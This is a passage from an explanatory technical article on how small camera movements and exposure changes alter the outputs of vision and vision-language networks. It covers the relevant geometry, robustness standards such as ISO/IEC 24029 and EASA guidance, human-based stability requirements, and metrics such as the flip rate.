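# Sensitivity of vision networks to small camera and viewpoint changes, as a reliability requirement

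## What a small camera change does to an image, and what engineers ask of the output

A vision network is a program that learns from examples to give an answer about a picture, such as the name of an object, a box around a pedestrian or the next movement of a robot arm. Engineers who build machines around these networks want the answer to hold when the camera turns by a fraction of a degree, moves by a centimetre or exposes the picture slightly differently. Often it does not. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested RetinaNet, a network that finds and names objects in photographs, on two copies of a picture that differed by a shift of at most one pixel. RetinaNet labelled an animal an elephant in one copy and a cow in the other.

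Sometimes a small shift changes the network's confidence. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) took a photograph of a golf ball, 256 pixels on a side, and slid a 224-pixel window sideways across it to cut out 32 images. Every image contained the whole ball. The probability that DINOv2, a large network from Meta, assigned to "golf ball" rose and fell drastically over shifts of a few pixels.

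### What goes in and what comes out

A vision network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side holds about 150,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic. A network that labels pictures outputs one score per label (1,000 labels for networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs), and the label with the highest score is the answer. Some networks instead output an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarises the picture for another program to use.

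When an image shifts by one pixel, almost every position in the grid takes on its neighbour's values. This changes very little in a patch of clear sky, but the values change sharply along the edge of an elephant's ear. A shift that a person cannot see therefore changes most of the input, and whether the output stays the same depends on the network's design and training.

The usual test of a network is its held-out accuracy, the share of correct outputs on test images not used in training. These images normally show each scene from only one camera position, so the score doesn't show what the network would have output if the camera had been a centimetre to the left.

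### Turning the camera and moving it

In the pinhole model of a camera, a point Z metres in front of the camera and X metres to the side appears x = fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For example, a camera with f = 1,000 and an image 1,000 pixels wide has a horizontal field of view of about 53 degrees, which is ordinary.

Meng (2026), in *ParaScale*, differentiates that equation to get the image motion for any small movement of the camera. For a camera that turns left or right by a small angle ω (in radians) while it moves sideways by T<sub>x</sub> and forward by T<sub>z</sub>, the horizontal part is

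$$\Delta x \approx \frac{xT_z - fT_x}{Z} - \left(f + \frac{x^2}{f}\right)\omega$$

Distance (Z) appears only in the first term, the one for movement, so turning the camera shifts near and far objects equally. At the centre of the image, where x = 0, a turn of 0.001 radians (about 0.057 degrees) shifts an object by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 pixel. Moving the camera 1 cm sideways shifts an object 10 m away by 1,000 × 0.01 / 10 = 1 pixel, and an object 2 m away by 5 pixels.

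| Camera change | Shift of a point 2 m away | Shift of a point 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 0.057° left or right (point at the centre) | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
| Moves 1 cm sideways | 5 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Moves 1 cm forward (point 500 pixels from the centre) | 2.5 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Rolls 0.057° about its viewing axis (point 500 pixels from the centre) | 0.5 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

These movements are tiny. Lifting one end of a 10 cm mounting bracket by a tenth of a millimetre turns the camera by 0.057 degrees. But many systems shrink the image before passing it to the network. If 1,000 camera pixels become 256, one pixel of the network's input corresponds to nearly four on the sensor, so the camera has to turn about 0.22 degrees to shift the input by one pixel.

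When the camera turns, the x²/f term in the formula makes points at the left and right edges of this image move by 1.25 pixels while the centre moves by one. A single homography, a 3-by-3 matrix that maps each point in one view to its place in the other, still describes the movement of the whole image. *PIS3R* (2025), a paper on stitching photographs together, derives this homography for a camera that only rotates.

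Sideways movement changes the image in a more complicated way, because near objects shift more than distant ones. If a post stands 2 m away in front of a wall 10 m away, moving the camera 1 cm shifts the post five pixels and the wall one. The post then hides a four-pixel strip of wall on one side and reveals another strip on the other. This is parallax, and no single homography reproduces it unless the scene is flat. Someone with only a photograph can warp it to imitate a small turn fairly well, but to imitate a sideways move they also need to know how far away everything is and what was behind the post.

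Changing the exposure brightens or darkens the whole image without moving anything in it, but this can matter too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that ordinary adjustments of brightness, contrast and file compression altered the embeddings of six large networks from OpenAI and Meta, and worsened the performance of programs that relied on them.

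### What happens at the edge of the picture

When a camera turns slightly to the right, a column of pixels drops off the left edge of the image and a new column enters on the right, showing part of the world that was previously out of view. This is a realistic shift. Shifman and Weiss made their golf-ball windows this way, reasoning that a small rotation of a real camera has this effect.

A lot of research uses a cyclic shift instead, in which the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Ordinary cameras don't do this, but a cyclic shift keeps every pixel, so researchers can build a network and prove that its answer will never change under one. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) presents such a network and states that no similar guarantee can exist for realistic shifts in general, because the object may leave the frame. It also lists real cases of cyclic shifts. A 360-degree camera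 has no left or right edge, so turning it shifts the panorama cyclically. An object moving over a uniform background gives the same picture as a cyclic shift of the whole frame, which can happen in medical images.

The elephant whose label changed to cow is an example of the uniform background case. Manfredi and Wang placed each photograph inside a slightly larger black frame and shifted it within that frame, so only black pixels entered or left the image. This isolates the effect of position because no part of the scene is lost, but a camera would hardly ever take such a picture.

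### Same answer or matching answer

A nuisance transformation is a change to the image that should not matter for the task. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as anything that affects the image but carries no information about the right answer. In symbols, I(y; n) = 0, where I is the information that the answer y and the nuisance n give about each other. *Visual Representations* (2014) notes that a nuisance for one task may be informative for another. For example, a cup's position in the frame is irrelevant to recognizing it as a cup, but a robot needs that position to pick it up.

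An object's position in the image carries some information about what it is, because photographers put their subjects in the middle and sofas stand on floors. Position therefore doesn't strictly meet the definition of a nuisance. But a one-pixel shift changes almost none of that information, so shifts that small can safely be treated as a nuisance.

Sensitivity is how much a nuisance transformation of the input changes a system's output. If the output stays exactly the same, the system is invariant to that transformation. A flip occurs when the system predicts a different label or answer for the transformed image than for the original, whether or not either prediction is correct.

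Whether a network's answer flips doesn't always show how much its output has changed. A network that gives "cow" 51% and "elephant" 49% will flip if two points move from one to the other, while a network whose confidence in "golf ball" falls from 95% to 55% has changed far more without flipping. Some real flips are not near-ties. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model (a model that answers text questions about images), whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but after a cyclic shift of two pixels it answered "no". Across different shifts, its probability for the answer swung widely instead of staying near one half.

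For many tasks, the output should change predictably when the image is transformed. This property is called equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write it as φ(gx) ≈ M<sub>g</sub>φ(x), where x is the image, g the transformation, φ the network and M<sub>g</sub> a fixed rule for adjusting the output. Transforming the image and then running the network should give the same result as running the network and then applying the rule. Invariance is the special case in which the rule leaves the output unchanged.

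**Naming an object** calls for invariance, so an elephant should get the same label when the camera moves a centimetre to the left. The answer may change if the elephant is pushed out of the frame or if the question is partly about position. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues note that rotating a picture could change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?"

**Drawing a box around an object** calls for equivariance. Manfredi and Wang describe the ideal detector as one whose predictions shift with the image but otherwise stay the same. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) specifies that the box's anchor point should move with the image, while its width, its height and the network's confidence should not change. If the camera moves sideways rather than only turning, the correct boxes shift by different amounts depending on distance, for example five pixels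 for the object 2 m away and one pixel for the object 10 m away.

**Estimating its distance** is trickier, because moving the camera can change the true answer. Turning the camera on the spot does not change the distance, and moving it 1 cm sideways changes the distance to an object 10 m straight ahead by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Moving it 1 cm forward changes the distance by 1 cm, and the output should change by the same amount. The larger danger is a system that relies on the camera's angle without checking it. Suppose a camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, and the system calculates distance from where an object touches the ground. By the pinhole equation, a point on the road 50 m away appears 30 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tips by 0.057 degrees, the same point appears 29 pixels below the row where the system expects the horizon, and the system calculates a distance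 of 51.7 m. A one-pixel error, which should make no difference to naming the object, therefore changes the distance estimate by 1.7 m.

**Commands to a robot arm** may or may not need to change when the camera moves, depending on their coordinate frame. Say a cup stands 1 m in front of the camera, and the camera turns by 0.057 degrees. The cup has not moved relative to the base of the arm, so a command in the base's frame should stay the same. But it has moved about a millimetre to the side relative to the camera, so a command in the camera's frame has to change. Both commands describe the same physical movement, and converting one into the other requires the camera's extrinsics, which are its position and orientation relative to the robot.

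A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements, may never receive the camera's extrinsics (its position and orientation). If it has trained with the camera in one place, it can learn a link between pixels and movements that is right only for that place. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) gives this as the reason that moving the camera hurts such models far more than changing the lighting does. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) describes one remedy from earlier work, which is to give the model the extrinsics as an extra input. Model design does seem able to reduce the problem. In simulation, the model in *VersaCamVLA* (2026) lost less than one percentage point of its success rate at unfamiliar camera positions, while a comparison model lost 16.

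### Why engineers ask for low sensitivity

A machine's camera setup changes during use and repair. Engines and rough roads shake the camera. A mechanic who removes it to replace a windscreen may put it back a fraction of a degree out of line. If a factory replaces a broken camera with one whose focal length is 1,010 pixels instead of 1,000, every point 500 pixels from the image centre moves outward by five pixels. Recalibration corrects some of these changes by measuring the camera's position and orientation (its extrinsics) again, but it is done on a schedule, so it can't correct for vibration that moves the camera between one frame and the next.

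The other reason is that later parts of a system act on every output. A person looking through a photo album can ignore one wrong label, but a program that plans a car's path uses every label it receives, and a change in the label can cause damage even when both labels are wrong.

The clearest example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which did not involve a moved camera. An Uber test car, driving itself at night, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system, working mainly from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then changed its classification of her several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it mostly predicted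 that she would stay where she was. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The flips were one of several causes. The system also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. But a tracker that had kept its history would have accumulated several seconds of evidence that something was crossing the road. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a label changes. The problem can be fixed in the network or in whatever uses its output.

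*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) cites evidence that a change of viewpoint can make the embedding inside a single robot model drift, which disrupts the modules that turn that embedding into movement.

Engineers want low sensitivity in addition to accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label never changes its answer but is useless. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that a reliable model should give identical answers when the image moves a few pixels to the side.

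### Ordinary changes and attacks

The changes described so far are not intended to cause harm. A separate and larger body of research studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a network fail, typically by searching for the small change in pixel values that causes the largest error in that network. Both kinds of change can be invisible to a person, and they are easy to confuse.

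Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, stress the difference between ordinary image changes and adversarial attacks. They applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every image, without searching for one that would fool the network, and the top label still changed for up to 30% of images in their harshest set-up. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to ordinary changes as average performance over the changes a camera is likely to meet, weighted by how often each occurs, and robustness to attacks as performance under the worst change within a small size limit.

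Ordinary and adversarial robustness are still related. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines both using the set of inputs that a network gets wrong. Ordinary robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image falls outside that set. Adversarial robustness is the chance that no input within a given small distance of an image is in the set. A network can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a few nearby errors are enough for someone searching for them.

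Shifman and Weiss also test an intermediate case, in which an imaginary adversary picks the most damaging shift from a short list of small, realistic ones. This test is relevant to cameras even without a real attacker. There are nine ways to shift an image by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, counting no shift, and a shaking camera that takes 30 pictures a second can pass through all nine within a few seconds. If one of them makes the network call the elephant a cow, the camera will probably produce that shift by chance.

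## How the requirement is written in standards and specifications

To test whether a network tolerates a shaking camera, an engineer has to know which changes to the image count, how large they can be, what the output should do in response and how often the network may fail. Official documents on neural networks are fairly clear about what the output should do, but mostly leave the other three choices to whoever builds the system.

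### International standards

The most detailed official definitions come from ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard that covers mathematical proofs about neural networks. It defines four properties. "Stability" is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and "sensitivity" is the extent to which the output varies. "Relevance" ranks the inputs by how strongly each affects the output. "Reachability" describes whether an AI agent can get into a particular set of states, for example whether a robot arm that the network controls can hit the table.

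When a camera may have moved slightly, a stability requirement suits networks that output labels, and a sensitivity requirement suits networks that output bounding boxes or distances. A reachability requirement is useful when the network's output also moves the camera, because a slightly wrong command then changes the next image.

In the published text, a note under the definition of sensitivity states that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when a change is informative. This is the opposite of what the definition implies. It is probably an editing mistake, since the note was correct in the 2022 draft.

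A more important edit concerns ordinary variation in a network's input, for which ISO/IEC gives examples such as weather, lighting and a patient lying at a slightly different angle in a scanner. The 2022 draft says such variation is typically not expected to change the network's output. The published standard replaces the word "output" with "robustness". The draft wording came close to requiring that answers stay the same, while the published wording is nearly circular, since robustness is what is being assessed.

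The ISO/IEC standard includes one worked example of a geometric change. An engineer can specify that if a network correctly classifies an image as a car, it must also classify every copy rotated by up to 5 degrees as a car. The 5 degrees is an illustration, not a limit. Rotating the image imitates only one camera movement, a roll about the viewing axis. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in the previous section, a 5-degree roll moves a point 500 pixels from the centre by about 44 pixels, far more than a loose bracket would cause. A network could meet this specification and still change its answer when the camera turns 0.057 degrees to the left.

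ISO/IEC calls the rotation example a local property because it covers only one image and its altered copies. Proving it for that image does not prove it for any other. A global property covers every possible input, but engineers struggle to write one for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

The standard also requires a description of the network's domain (the set of inputs it is meant to handle) in terms of clearly defined attributes. One example describes a face-recognition system that is meant for faces at least 40 pixels on a side and performs worse once the camera's angle moves far enough from straight on. An installer can use this description to position the camera, but it doesn't limit how much the system's answer may change between two permitted camera positions.

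An engineer can pose a stability question in closed or open form. In the closed form, they set a threshold and check whether the output's variation stays under it. In the open form, they look for the largest range of inputs over which the output is stable. The open form would suit a camera mount well, because the result could be expressed in degrees.

Part 3 of the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers tests on samples of data instead of proofs. ISO/IEC circulated it for comment as a draft dated 8 December 2025. It defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". At the start of a project, the organisation that builds the system has to list the perturbations it should withstand, and should describe their type, variability and intensity and justify the list.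 It also has to fix a pass mark before the assessment, based on the task, the setting and good practice. The draft mentions invariance to rotation as a possible test but sets no angle or pass mark.

The draft describes two tests that are especially relevant to cameras. One measures how much performance drops between ordinary and unusual conditions, which normally requires images with known correct answers. The other changes each image and measures how often the output fails to respond as it should. When the output should stay the same, this frequency is the flip rate, and measuring it doesn't require known correct answers.

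Some of the draft's other provisions would help with a moving camera. Testers have to try each perturbation separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, which is sensible because a camera on a rough road shakes while its exposure changes. After deployment, the organisation has to collect data regularly and repeat the assessment with the same pass marks. The draft also allows an organisational solution, in which the system detects a problem with its input and hands control to a person. For a camera that has slipped in its mount, that may be easier than building a network that tolerates the slip.

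### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, has one objective for performance on the test data (LM-09) and a separate one for stability (LM-12). To meet LM-12, a company has to verify that the trained model is stable across its whole operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in. A company following this guidance therefore can't offer accuracy on the test data as its evidence of stability.

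For objective LM-12, EASA suggests testing with the input fluctuations a company expects during operation, such as sensor noise. The tests should include both ordinary and edge cases. LM-13 covers robustness to adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended domain, and deliberately misleading inputs. A slightly turned camera would fit best under LM-12, but that objective does not specify which fluctuations to test, how large they should be, or what failure rate is acceptable. This could matter because the concept paper's use cases include a system that uses a camera to guide landings.

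EASA expected a research project called MLEAP to refine its suggested methods for LM-13. It published the project's final report in May 2024, after the project's partners tried tools on three aviation problems, including maintenance inspection by camera. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet objectives like LM-13.

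In a summary for a September 2026 conference, EASA lists two newer proposals. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. It published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA says Issue 03 extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to operations that don't require a person to be present. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

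EASA wrote the 2025 notice in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which includes Article 15. Article 15 requires AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and does not mention cameras. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases.

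Article 15(2) leaves measurement to benchmarks and methodologies that others will develop. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) analyse the article to help those developers and the people drafting harmonised standards and European Commission guidelines. If the harmonised standards follow the pattern of ISO/IEC 24029, the law will refer companies to standards that require each company to choose its own perturbations and pass marks.

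### A requirement based on human vision

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) are much more explicit about how large a change a network should tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, they propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. They turn this into two requirements that a computer can check.

They first need a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of the editing software would be a poor measure, because brightening a dark photograph makes the objects in it easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change between an image x and its altered copy x′ as

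$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1 \\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VSNR and VIF are existing formulas that predict how people perceive image quality. VSNR is infinite when a person could not see the change. VIF is 1 when the changed image is as good as the original, less than 1 when it is worse and more than 1 when it is better. So Δ<sub>v</sub> is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image, and rises towards 1 as the image degrades.

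**Correctness-preservation** requires that a network's performance does not fall under changes that people tolerate:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

Here f is the network, f* gives the correct answers, and m is a performance measure such as accuracy. P<sub>X</sub> stands for the original images and P<sub>T,t<sub>c</sub></sub> for altered images with a visual change of at most t<sub>c</sub>, the point at which human accuracy starts to drop.

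**Prediction-preservation** requires that individual outputs stay the same:

$$s(f, P_{T,t_p}) \ge s(f, P_{T,\epsilon})$$

For a network that names objects, s is the share of image pairs on which the network's label stays the same, or one minus the flip rate. The limit t<sub>p</sub> is the visual change at which people begin to change their answers. The right-hand side is the same share measured only on images with a visual change of at most ε. The formula does not use the correct labels.

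Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation by testing ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on three photographs and two brightened copies of each. The network labelled one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly, or 33% in both cases, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. But it kept its original label on only five of the six copies (83%). The target was 100%, because it had kept every label on the three least brightened copies, so it failed prediction-preservation. The label that changed must have been wrong both before and after, since otherwise the share of copies labelled correctly would not have been 33%.

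Prediction-preservation sets its target from the network's own consistency under very small changes, so a network that is already unstable gets an easier target. This weakness matters for small camera movements. In the harshest set-up that Azulay and Weiss tried, one-pixel changes altered the top label on up to 30% of images. If the same formula were applied to shifts, with one pixel as the smallest change, the target for larger shifts could be as low as 70%, and the network could pass despite the label flips that worry engineers. A fixed limit on the flip rate would avoid this.

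### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu and colleagues chose the changes by starting with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in a computer vision system. Two software packages offered 50 ways to alter an image. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, 31 could vary smoothly in strength, and the researchers tested eight.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". Hu and colleagues kept the viewing time short to try to make the comparison with machines fairer. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight changes, five people judged each image in 1,000 pairs of originals and altered copies, which gave 80,000 answers for the ImageNet photographs. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual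 change and used a statistical test to find where people performed worse than they had on the originals.

| Change to the photograph | Accuracy limit (t<sub>c</sub>) | Same-answer limit (t<sub>p</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
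| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These limits come from the paper's results table; its text gives slightly lower ones for brightness (0.8 and 0.86). Most are high, so people could still pick out cars in badly degraded pictures. Contrast is unusual because people's accuracy held up until a visual change of 0.77, but their individual answers started to shift at 0.28.

The limits also depend on the images. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry images, the same-answer limit for contrast was 0.86 instead of 0.28. They warn that the results apply only to one task, one type of image and one kind of change. A company with a new camera or task would need a new experiment. Hu and colleagues say this takes far less human effort than labelling a training set.

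They then checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very strict. ResNet50 scored 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on copies with Gaussian noise. To pass, it had to beat its score on the originals by a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about one percentage point, which would have required an impossible score of 100.5% on the noisy images.

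On the ImageNet photographs, every classifier met the target for accuracy and consistency or missed it by less than one percentage point, as one would expect when the task is only to decide whether the picture shows a car. The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 were larger. When the contrast changed, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3%, and it gave the same answer as before on only 88.8% of the images.

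Rankings based on the two requirements sometimes disagreed. The classifier that ranked first of six for accuracy under Gaussian noise ranked fifth for keeping its predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a reliability gap that accuracy alone would have missed. The idea is sound, but all six classifiers were within little more than a tenth of a percentage point of each other on that measure, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

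### Where the human yardstick does not reach

All eight changes alter the colour, sharpness or noise of a picture, and none moves the camera. Hu and colleagues deliberately concentrated on changes that degrade image quality. Their measure would not work for a shift, because VIF applies to changes that weaken the signal or add noise at each place in the picture, and a shift moves the signal somewhere else. A picture shifted by one pixel looks identical to a person, but a place-by-place comparison of the two copies shows differences along every edge.

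For small camera movements, though, an experiment on human tolerance might not add much, because people can still recognise a car after the picture moves by one pixel or fifty. The useful limit is how far the camera can actually move, which has to be measured on the machine. Suppose tests on a vehicle show that vibration and repairs shift the camera by no more than 0.2 degrees and 1 cm from its intended position. The specification could require that, for any movement within those limits, the label changes on at most one image pair in a thousand and each box lands within two pixels of its geometrically predicted position. These figures are invented, but a real specification needs figures of this kind, and neither the ISO/IEC documents nor EASA's objectives supply them.

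Human vision can also be the wrong standard. Suppose a medical scan contains a faint spot that most doctors miss. If someone blurs the scan until the spot disappears, the doctors will give the same answer before and after. Under the human rule the network should also keep its answer, even though the evidence of disease is gone, so a network that correctly detected the spot and then changed its answer would violate the rule. The standard can be too lenient as well. Participants in the car experiment began to change their answers after fairly small losses of contrast, and beyond that point prediction-preservation places no requirement on the network, which might be able to do better.

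For medical scans, the patient's body is a better reference than what a doctor can see in the images. ISO/IEC's example of a patient lying at a slightly different angle suggests how this could work. Two scans taken minutes apart show the same body, so the diagnosis should be the same regardless of what a human reader can see in them.

### Changes that must alter the answer

A network that labels every picture "car" satisfies both of Hu and colleagues' requirements, because both formulas compare the network's results on changed pictures only with its own results on the originals. A specification therefore also needs a minimum accuracy and a list of changes that must alter the output.

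The requirement has to list the specific changes that should not affect the network's output, because the number of pixels that change is a poor guide to whether the output should change. Turning the camera by 0.057 degrees changes almost every pixel, yet the label on a traffic light should stay the same. Only a few dozen pixels change when a distant light goes from red to green, but the car's behaviour should change completely.

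*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models respond to small image edits that change the correct answer to a question. It uses 687 pairs of images, with one question per pair. An edit might add an object for the model to count, change a printed weight from 8 kg to 4 kg, or tilt a mirror so that a beam of light lands somewhere else. Three quarters of the pairs are computer-generated puzzles, and the rest are edited versions of problems from a collection of visual mathematics questions.

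Their main measure of excessive invariance is the collapse rate. This is how often a model gives the same answer for both images in a pair, counting only pairs where it gets at least one image right. The correct answers always differ, so a good model would score zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly for both images in 81% of pairs and had a collapse rate of 7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 6%. Older and smaller models did much worse. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both images right in 23% of pairs and collapsed on 51%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model that changed its answer about the monarch butterflies after a two-pixel shift, got both right in 9% and collapsed on 53%. So a model that is too sensitive to irrelevant changes can still miss changes that should alter its answer.

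A low collapse rate is not enough either, because a model that answers at random would rarely repeat itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a control on five models, making edits of similar size to parts of the picture irrelevant to the answer.

| Model | Answer changed after an edit that mattered | Answer changed after an edit that did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |
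| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini came second on edits that mattered, but it changed its answer after 40% of the edits that should have made no difference, so some of its apparent responsiveness is instability. Qwen3.6-Plus did well on both kinds of edit, at least on these puzzles.

Models collapsed less often as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant evidence. Some also repeated their first answer when shown the two images one after the other in a single conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus did so on 39% of pairs, compared with a collapse rate of 7% when it was shown the images separately, though the two rates were counted slightly differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate hardly changed. This is a warning for any system that monitors a scene continuously and keeps its earlier answers in memory, because steady output could mean that the system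 is repeating those answers instead of using the new images.

The puzzles are very different from the pictures that a car or a robot takes, so an engineer would have to make pairs of pictures for the specific task. For a car, these could include the same junction with the light red and then green, and the same crossing with and without a pedestrian. Photographing each scene from several slightly different camera positions would let one set of pictures test both whether the network's output stays the same when the camera moves slightly and whether it changes when the light changes or a pedestrian appears.

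## How sensitivity is measured, and why accuracy does not fix it

A limit on how often a network may change its answer needs a way to measure those changes. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same network, so it is easiest to compare them on one small example.

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a cow or an elephant. An engineer runs it on ten photographs and on three copies of each, shifted sideways by one, two and three pixels. The invented results below give the probability the network assigns to the label it chose for the original. Because there are only two labels, the answer flips whenever this probability drops below 0.50.

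| Image | Original label correct? | Original | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 |
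| 8 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 |

### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of pairs (an original and one shifted copy) on which the label changes:

$$F = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(T_s x_i)\neq \hat y(x_i)\big]$$

N is the number of images (10), n is the number of shifts (3), T<sub>s</sub>x<sub>i</sub> is image i after shift s, and ŷ is the network's label. The term in brackets is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The label flips for six of the 30 shifted copies, so the flip rate is 20%. Shifman and Weiss report one minus the flip rate and call it consistency.

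The flip rate alone does not show that half of the six flips come from image 9. It also gives image 4, which fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the same weight as image 5, which fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The rate also depends on how severe the tester's changes are. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* that high consistency may mean only that the changes were too mild to affect the model.

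Worst-case stability is the share of images whose label survives every shift in the set:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{s}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(T_s x_i)= \hat y(x_i)\big]$$

Images 4, 5, 6 and 9 each flip at least once, so worst-case stability is 60%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of images that flip at least once, here 40%, as image vulnerability. This measure does not distinguish image 4, which flips once, from image 9, which flips every time.

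Worst-case stability cannot rise as a tester adds more shifts, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both tested the same shifts. Readers also have to check what a paper means by "flip rate". Jung and colleagues report 9.6% for GPT-5.5, which appears to be the share of images that flipped at least once in 15 random changes of exposure. The share of individual exposure changes that caused a flip could be anywhere from 0.64%, if each affected image flipped once, to 9.6%, if each flipped all 15 times.

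### Measuring the change in probability

Azulay and Weiss pair the flip rate with a second measure, the mean absolute change in the probability of the original label:

$$M = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big|\,p_{c_i}(T_s x_i)-p_{c_i}(x_i)\,\big|,\qquad c_i=\hat y(x_i)$$

The 30 changes in the table add up to 3.00, so the mean is 0.10. Azulay and Weiss use this measure to check that flips do not all come from near-ties. Image 3 contributes 0.80 of the 3.00, although its prediction never flips.

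The mean change can be misleading because it depends on how extreme the network's probabilities are. If an engineer rescales the network's final scores so that every probability moves closer to one half, the labels and the flip rate stay the same, but the mean change falls even though the network is no steadier.

A measure from Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, lies between the two. They compare two networks on the same image, but the formula works equally well for one network on two images:

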